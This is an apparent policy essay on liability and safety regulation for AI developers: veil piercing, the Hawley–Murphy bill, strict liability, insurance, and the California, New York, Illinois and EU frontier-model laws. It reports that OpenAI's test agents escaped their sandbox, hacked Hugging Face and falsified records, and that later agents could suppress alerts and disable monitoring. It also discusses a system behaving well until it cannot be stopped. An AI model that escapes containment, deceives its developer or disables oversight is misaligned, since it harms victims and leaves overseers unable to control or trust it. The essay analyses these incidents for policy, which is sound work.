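A court can sometimes make an owner pay a company's debts, despite the usual limit on investors' losses. Lawyers call this "piercing the corporate veil". In Florida, a plaintiff must prove that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and caused the plaintiff's loss by doing so.

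This test depends very little on what an AI system did or whether anyone predicted it. OpenAI has a large staff, outside investors and, according to Florida, a value of more than $850 billion, so it is hardly a front for Altman, and Florida does not claim that it is. The route would be more useful against someone who put a dangerous agent into a company with no money so that the agent's victims could collect nothing.

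### Whether executives should pay

The main argument for personal liability is that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, even when an executive made the decision. An executive who rushes a launch may gain if it succeeds, while others suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. Penalties for a thousand wilful violations of Florida's statute would total at most $10 million, which is trivial for OpenAI but would worry most executives. Personal liability would deter executives more than it would compensate victims, since no individual could pay for a catastrophe.

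Fairness is a serious objection to convicting people who did not know about an offence. Four justices dissented in *Dotterweich*, and Justice Frank Murphy wrote that guilt should be personal. The majority accepted that the rule was harsh but preferred to put the burden on people who could at least have informed themselves rather than on a public that could not. That reasoning is less convincing for AI, because companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse but have no equally reliable way to control a model. It is much more convincing when an executive has overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

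Personal liability could also make executives too cautious, because they would bear the penalty for a bad launch but receive only part of the benefit of a good one. That caution is more acceptable for a system that might do irreversible harm than for one that helps people write letters. A rule based on what executives knew also rewards them for not asking about risks. The rule in *Park* avoids this because ignorance is no defence.

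Insurance weakens the deterrent effect of personal liability. Companies insure their directors and officers against legal costs and settlements, so shareholders may end up paying through the premiums. After two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Legislators can limit this protection, as in Germany, where a company that insures its management board must leave each member with at least 10% of any loss, up to a cap tied to salary. Insurance also cannot cover a prison sentence. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives under the *Park* rule, although prosecutors had not shown that the executives knew their eggs carried salmonella.

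Legislators could also require an executive to take responsibility before any harm occurs. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly sign a false certificate can go to prison. A similar law could require a named executive to certify, before each hacking test, that staff had checked the sandbox and resolved every earlier alert. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the executive knew the certificate was false, but not that anyone foresaw what the agents would do.

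## The AI Agent Accountability Act and other proposals to widen liability

Most US hacking law applies only to people who meant to break in or knew they were doing so. A company whose AI agents break in without its knowledge therefore has a good defence. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to remove that defence. Other proposals would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. But a company cannot pay more than it has, which limits what any of these proposals can do about a catastrophe.

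### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act would set different liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit or attempt a hacking offence.

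Neither test requires proof that anyone at the company wanted a break-in. The need for that proof was the main obstacle to a CFAA case over Hugging Face. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, and it knew they could hack because it was measuring how well they did it. A case under the bill would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and the June alert would be important evidence. Hugging Face would still have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which Weil sees as the difficulty in a negligence claim. Prosecutors could not use the new offence for the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

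The bill might help future victims recover the cost of cleaning up after a break-in. Negligence law may not cover that cost, but the CFAA does. If the new civil claim uses the CFAA's definition of loss, a company could recover what it spent even if its servers weren't damaged.

It is less clear whose recklessness matters. MeriTalk's summary describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. If a court had to find the agent itself reckless, it would face the problem Tokson raised, that judges may not be ready to attribute a state of mind to anything that is not human. Hawley seems to have meant the operator's recklessness. In a *Washington Post* op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, a freight broker whose agent wrecked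 the warehouse firm's servers would probably be convicted if it had ignored an earlier break-in, but probably not if it had never heard of an agent breaking into anything.

The bill is stricter on developers than Hawley's op-ed. In the op-ed, he wrote of "reckless" design and of charging companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The bill he announced two days later also covers developers that had reason to know, which is closer to carelessness than recklessness. An agent that writes code well can probably get into a badly defended computer, so nearly every developer of capable agents would have reason to know that its agents are capable of crime. Liability would then depend almost entirely on the developer's safeguards.

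Congress has made carelessness a crime before, in the Clean Water Act, which punishes negligent pollution. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a railway supervisor's conviction under the act after a contractor's digger ruptured an oil pipeline. His sentence included six months in prison. But Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that lawyers at a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. The bill partly meets that concern, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would commit no offence.

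Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". A company cannot go to prison, so prosecutors would need a case against a particular person. An engineer who read an alert and dismissed it would be easier to convict than a chief executive who never heard about it. The bill would reach company heads more reliably if it also held senior officers responsible for offences they had the authority to prevent, as food and drug law does.

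### The bill's prospects

In his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, Murphy says that the senators "announced" the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced it, meaning they formally filed it in the Senate. The difference will stop mattering in January 2027, when the current Congress ends and any bill that has not passed lapses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes the bill among the proposals that the next Congress may take up.

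Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Hawley would be one of the 11, but he is at odds with much of his party.

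At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, most of the other Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Their concern has some basis, because a US court would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese developer whose agents hacked an American company, even if a US statute covered it. American developers would therefore bear more of the cost. Their losses would depend on the price of reasonable safeguards, and some of the precautions missing in July, such as acting on an alert, cost little.

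### The CLAIM Act and strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her own draft bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The warehouse firm is an example of a third party, because it never bought or used the agent that harmed it. Accounts of the draft's scope differ. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes claims for damages by people harmed by AI systems, while Crowell & Moring mention only hacking incidents.

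How much the draft would help the warehouse firm depends on what the firm would have to prove. Merely confirming that developers owe strangers a duty of care would add little, since tort law already imposes one, but removing the need to prove carelessness would change the result in many cases.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress at Hawley's hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call. He thinks state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices are flexible enough to deal with AI, but that the need to prove intent could limit the use of criminal law.

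Weil supports a version of strict liability that legislators have proposed in Rhode Island and New York. It applies when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human had done it. A user who intended or carelessly allowed the conduct is liable, and so is any intermediary, such as a company that retrained the model, that was similarly at fault. If neither the user nor any intermediary was at fault, the developer is liable regardless of the care it took.

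If the developer were automatically liable, the warehouse firm whose servers were destroyed after the broker's agent guessed a password would no longer have to show that the developer should have tested the agent better. OpenAI's argument that its agents escaped through an unknown flaw would not help it, although under the Hawley–Murphy bill it might show that OpenAI's safeguards had been reasonable. However, as Weil describes the rule, the developer is automatically liable only when nobody further down the chain from developer to user was at fault. If the broker was slightly careless and had no money, the warehouse firm might still have to prove the developer's negligence. Legislators could prevent that by making the developer pay whatever a careless user cannot.

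A court can also compare an AI agent with a human more easily when the agent breaks into a computer than when it makes a mistaken diagnosis or a bad investment. A human who guesses a password and enters a stranger's computer has plainly done wrong, but a doctor who misses a rare disease may not have. If an AI system missed the disease, a court would have to decide how good a doctor the system should have been.

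Two earlier proposals in Congress rely on product liability. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would settle a question that most US states have left open. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft bill of nearly 300 pages in March 2026. It would allow claims for negligence and strict liability, and would cover financial harm as well as injury and property damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

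Blackburn's draft also treats a deployer that substantially modifies an AI system as its developer. A company that stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and deployed it could not blame the company that had trained the model with those safeguards. If both companies had contributed to the harm, the victim could collect full damages from either.

### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

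The European Union has already adopted a form of strict liability for AI. Its revised 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

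The directive addresses Weil's complaint that the defendant holds the evidence. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

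But the directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, or damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the warehouse firm either. A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, which would rule out claims over a research model that escaped from an internal test in the United States. The directive is much better suited to cases such as a medical AI system misdiagnosing a patient.

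Free open-source software is exempt unless its maker supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Companies that give away open-weight models to attract paying customers may find it hard to qualify.

Manufacturers can still escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence. It could matter a great deal for advanced AI, because a developer might argue that nobody could have found the particular flaw that made its model misbehave. The claimant would reply that everyone knew such models were unreliable in general, and a court would have to choose how precisely to describe the defect. Judges face the same choice in negligence cases when they decide what the defendant could have foreseen.

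### Contracts that move the cost to customers

Developers can try to pass liability on to their business customers by contract, as one large AI provider does. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, says that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators" and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

A developer can get around some of those limits with an indemnity, a promise by the customer to reimburse it. The warehouse firm could still sue the developer and win, but the developer would then recover the money from the broker. Shifting the loss to the broker would weaken the incentive to make agents safer, because only the developer can retrain the model. The indemnity would also fail in a large accident, because the broker could not reimburse more than it is worth.

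Several of the proposals would restrict these terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes a part on "unconscionable liability limitations". According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting liability by contract, and Blackburn's draft would make similar terms unenforceable. The European directive stops manufacturers from limiting an injured person's claim by contract, but it generally lets companies divide the cost among themselves. That is sensible when both companies can bargain and the cost goes to whichever can prevent the harm more cheaply, but harder to defend when a small business has to accept standard terms.

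A contract cannot transfer criminal liability. If the Hawley–Murphy bill became law, a developer that had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place could be prosecuted even if its customer had signed a contract accepting responsibility.

### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that companies take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity when they could cause more harm than they can pay for.

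Suppose a developer tests agents in a way that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $10 billion to society. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion. Its expected payment is $1 billion, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. It would reject a $3 billion precaution that removed the whole risk.

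A value of $1 trillion is realistic, since Florida puts OpenAI's at more than $850 billion. But much of that value is profit that investors expect in the future, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe would sell for far less. A court would collect less than $1 trillion, so the developer would have less reason to take care than the example suggests.

Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability when the defendant cannot pay in full. Suppose that a precaution costs $0.8 billion and halves the risk, and that a court would regard a developer that took it as reasonably careful. The developer's costs would be as follows:

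| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without the precaution | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Expected damages with the precaution | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Total cost with the precaution | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

Under strict liability the developer saves money by leaving out the precaution, even though it would reduce expected harm by $5 billion. Under negligence the developer takes it, because a careful developer owes no damages. This is a problem for Weil's proposal, since strict liability is a weaker deterrent in the cases that worry him most. He would answer that negligence works this well only if courts know what precautions to demand, and he doubts that they do. In any case, the developer would not buy the $3 billion precaution under either rule.

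### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Weil wants courts to charge developers for large risks when smaller accidents reveal them. He proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter, and he would scale them to the uninsurable part of the risk. In the example, the developer expects to pay $1 billion for expected harm of $10 billion, which leaves a shortfall of $9 billion. Suppose the same way of testing has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, such as a break-in that does little damage. A court would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages for each such accident, because a 10% chance of paying $90 billion adds the missing $9 billion to the developer's expected liability. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay that, and it would then have reason to spend up to $10 billion on removing the danger.

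The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion, and a jury would have to choose between those figures based on testimony from opposing experts. Weil concedes that the risk may have been small in July, when, as far as he knew, the agents were only trying to get the test's answers.

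The size of the award needed also depends on how often smaller accidents happen. If the practice could be expected to cause 90 of them, an award of $100 million for each would be enough. If the chance of even one were below 0.9%, the award would have to exceed $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay.

Even a correct figure might encourage the wrong behaviour. A developer could reduce its payments by preventing the kind of accident that leads to lawsuits, without making a catastrophe less likely. It could also keep quiet about accidents it caused. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and a $90 billion bill would have given OpenAI a powerful reason to say nothing. A large discount for developers that promptly report their own accidents would reduce that temptation.

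US courts would probably not allow awards on this scale. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious, fraudulent or at least reckless conduct, so a merely careless developer would owe none. The Supreme Court also holds that grossly excessive awards violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it struck down $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a victim had spent $10 million cleaning up after a break-in, an award of $90 billion would be 9,000 times its loss.

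Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award although the plaintiff had lost only $19,000. Several justices relied partly on the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court explained that the potential harm at issue was harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming other people. Nearly all of the $90 billion would be for a risk to other people.

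A legislature has more freedom than a jury. It could make developers pay the state a penalty in proportion to the risk, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Or it could charge a fee for dangerous tests before anything went wrong, which would not be a punishment. Officials would then have to estimate the risk of each test, and if they could do that well, they could also order the developer to take the missing precautions.

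### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Weil's other remedy is to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that victims get paid even if the damages exceed what the developer is worth. Insurance can also make developers more careful if insurers inspect their work and charge less for better safeguards. If insurers cannot tell good safeguards from bad ones, insurance makes developers less careful, because they pay the same premium however they behave and the insurer bears the loss.

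Insurers would have trouble setting the price. Keith reports that experts at the October discussion gave two reasons: the technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. The second is harder to overcome. A fire insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down on the same day, but a single flaw might let agents escape from several developers at once. The sums are also too large for insurers to cover. At the end of 2024 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion in capital, about 7% of the $10 trillion in the example.

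The same experts discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not fully cover a nuclear accident and companies would not build reactors without insurance. Under the current rules, the owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Beyond that the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. After a serious release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

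The scheme has never had to cover a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at a US commercial reactor.

A copy of Price-Anderson would do more to compensate victims of moderate accidents than to prevent large ones. Its $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. The limit on liability would also weaken deterrence. In the example, a developer that could lose $1 trillion expects to pay $1 billion. If the whole industry owed at most $16 billion, the expected payment would be $16 million, shared among all its members. Congress accepted a limit in 1957 because it wanted companies to build reactors, but it would have less reason to encourage the riskiest AI development.

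The shared layer is more promising than the limit. Each reactor owner has to contribute after someone else's accident, so it has a reason to care how others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants. AI developers in a similar pool would have a financial reason to ask how their rivals isolate dangerous tests. But the pool would have few members, and one company's accident might be a sign that the others were about to have their own. The developers would also need to exchange safety information, and Hawley opposes exempting them from competition law so that they can work together.

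### If no court remains

Damages, penalties and insurance all require someone to collect afterwards. If a superintelligence killed most people or took power from their governments, nobody could collect even the developer's $1 trillion. The developer would expect to pay nothing for that outcome, so it would ignore the whole $10 billion of expected harm. To make up for this, it would have to pay $100 billion for each smaller accident instead of $90 billion. If no smaller accident came before the catastrophe, liability would not deter the developer at all.

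Defenders of liability can reply that it influences developers before a disaster happens. A developer that expects to pay for every break-in has a reason to isolate its tests and act on its alerts today, and the same habits may prevent something much worse. The record before July gives this argument some support, because OpenAI's agents misused the package server for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A developer that feared having to pay large damages for that misuse might have stopped the tests in June.

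The reply is weaker for a system that can tell when people are watching it. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book that an AI system might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being shut down or changed, and turn on its makers only once they could no longer stop it. Such a system would cause no smaller accidents beforehand that people could sue over. Liability could even make matters worse if it led developers to train away visible misbehaviour without removing its cause.

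Executives already have reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too. But an executive who believes a rival will build the system anyway may think holding back would save nobody, and the threat of damages afterward would not change that belief. Damages for smaller accidents might change it, since a rival in the same country would also have to pay them.

Earlier losses deter developers only if someone makes them pay. Hugging Face has not sued, and the lawsuits that others have brought against OpenAI are unresolved, so developers have not yet learned from the July intrusion that a break-in is expensive. Hawley, who took no position on whether AI threatens humanity, told reporters and colleagues that he would rather hold companies accountable than listen to "all of this talk about the end of the world". His bill might reduce that danger more than he claims, as long as prosecutors and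 attorneys general brought cases over small break-ins.

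## Safety duties on the largest developers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Damages and prosecutions come after harm, and a developer that has caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that impose duties on the largest AI developers before any harm occurs. These laws apply to companies, so they would still bind a developer whose model no longer followed anyone's instructions. But none of them requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, and the states' maximum penalties are tiny compared with the revenue of the biggest companies they cover.

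### Which developers the laws cover

To regulate superintelligence, a legislature needs a way to recognise it, but Rice's theorem rules out a universal test. All four laws instead start from the amount of computation used in training. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 chips running continuously would reach the threshold in about twelve days.

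New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The provider, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, can try to show that the model doesn't.

Most of the duties in the state laws fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York first defined large developers by computing power. It later adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates that amendment to 27 March 2026.

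The revenue test leaves a gap in enforcement. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three states cover only large frontier developers. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars to build a superintelligence, but had not yet sold anything, could neglect its duties without owing a penalty under those clauses. California's Attorney General might still try to sue it under the Unfair Competition Law.

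### What a large developer has to do

The main duty in each state is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the developer's own plan for dealing with catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The developer chooses the danger levels and the precautions, but it breaks the law if it ignores the plan.

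"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

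A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must send a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This second requirement could cover a system like OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release.

The AI Act addresses testing more directly. A provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offers a detailed way to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California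 requires developers to post their model reports on a public website, while under the AI Act they send similar information directly to regulators.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on what developers report about themselves. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and list any serious departures from the law. The developer then publishes a redacted copy.

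New York and Illinois also require registration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, contacts and major owners, including everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held company. A regulator or court would at least know whom to contact and who stood to profit. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the Act does not let officials reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

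Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the three state laws similar enough for developers to meet most of the Illinois requirements with modest adjustments. The main differences, with the EU added, are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; over $500 million revenue for most duties | Same | Same | 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
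| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, in more detail | Publish and follow | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing | As the developer's plan provides | As the developer's plan provides | As the developer's plan provides | Required, including adversarial testing |
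| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | If it causes death or injury, or catastrophic harm | Same | Same | No separate category |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a financial services office for registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration | European Commission |
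| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 2027; plan and audit 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

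California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but New York's Act does not. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General with reasonable evidence of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the statute. An engineer without such a job who saw agents misusing a server would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

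### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion would count

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if there are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion.

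One other category, which does not require injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour are exempt. The agents had got past OpenAI's isolation and falsified small parts of the record, so one could argue that the category applies. OpenAI would reply that it was running a hacking test, but it had designed that test to see whether agents could break into the software it gave them, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. It is harder to say whether the deception, rather than the hacking, showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

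KQED is therefore probably right that SB 53 did not require a report. The agents that OpenAI found in the autumn, which could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, look closer to what the legislators had in mind. But SB 53 would require a report only if an agent had actually used deception to do these things.

A reporting deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack the day after it connected the attack to its own agents. Earlier reports would have been more useful. Staff learned in late June that agents were misusing the package server, but nobody had been hurt and the state laws did not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone.

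OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would cover the July intrusion without requiring deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI also asked for stronger measures to stop models from getting round a developer's internal security, as the agents did in June.

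The answer under EU law is less clear. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Hugging Face kept running, and copying code and credentials probably does not do serious harm to property. The best argument is that the intrusion broke data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The Commission could argue this if the private data that the agents took included personal data about people in the EU.

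The Code of Practice is clearer, because signatories are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under that standard, OpenAI should have reported the intrusion by 25 July. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so it probably does not cover the research model. The Commission would have to base its case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and OpenAI could reply that it was testing an altered version.

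### How large the penalties are

Press reports put the annual revenue of the biggest AI companies in the tens of billions of dollars. For a developer that takes in $65 billion a year, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.0015% of revenue, or eight minutes' worth. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $1.95 billion, or eleven days' worth.

These figures are only a guide. Reported revenue is often an unaudited "run rate", which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The EU calculates its maximum fine from worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which could be much lower than the run rate for a fast-growing company.

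The states' penalties apply to each violation, so they can add up. If a developer hid 80 incidents that it should have reported, and each counted as a separate violation, it would owe at most $80 million in California, or 0.12% of the $65 billion, and at most $238 million in either New York or Illinois, or 0.37%. New York's original bill set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

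A fine of $1 million will not persuade such a company to delay a valuable release. The state laws may have more effect through other lawsuits. Under California's rules of evidence, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect the kind of victim who suffered it. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to investigate every alert before continuing a test, and had then failed to do so, Hugging Face could cite both the promise and the breach. Hugging Face would still have to show that SB 53 was meant to protect companies like itself, which is uncertain because the statute is about catastrophes.

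### What regulators have enforced

Regulators have enforced very little so far. New York's Act and the first Illinois duties do not take effect until January 2027. SB 53 was in force throughout the July intrusion, but no penalty under it appears to be public. Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relies on older laws, which do not require him to show that the intrusion was a critical safety incident. The Los Angeles Times report of the suit does not mention SB 53.

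Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are obeying the reporting rules. In California, incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027. Confidentiality can keep other attackers from learning about a weakness described in a report, but it also leaves the public dependent on the Attorney General to notice that a report is missing.

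The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The providers' duties began a year earlier, but those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

### Who could order a developer to stop

The three state laws don't let any official order a developer to stop training or running a dangerous model. Under these laws, a state's attorney general can only ask a court for money. By contrast, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, limit sales of the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. That would not stop a company in San Francisco from using the model in its own offices.

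Several federal proposals would go further. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes one, a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and would bar other federal agencies from suspending one. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

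Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. A judge might still be able to act, because the test concerns risk rather than past damage. But the government would need evidence that a catastrophe was near, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. The draft partly addresses this by requiring registered outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

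Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could take effect faster than one that needs a judge's approval first, but a mistaken or politically motivated order could also do more damage before a court reviewed it. A short emergency order that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it would be a reasonable compromise.

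Neither power would have stopped the July attack while it was happening, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. A halt in late June would have prevented it, but that would have required somebody to tell the government about the package server and officials to treat its misuse as a sign of imminent catastrophe. That seems unlikely, and a court would have been right to require more evidence. A power to pause one kind of test until the developer had repaired the sandbox would suit such a case better than a power reserved for emergencies.

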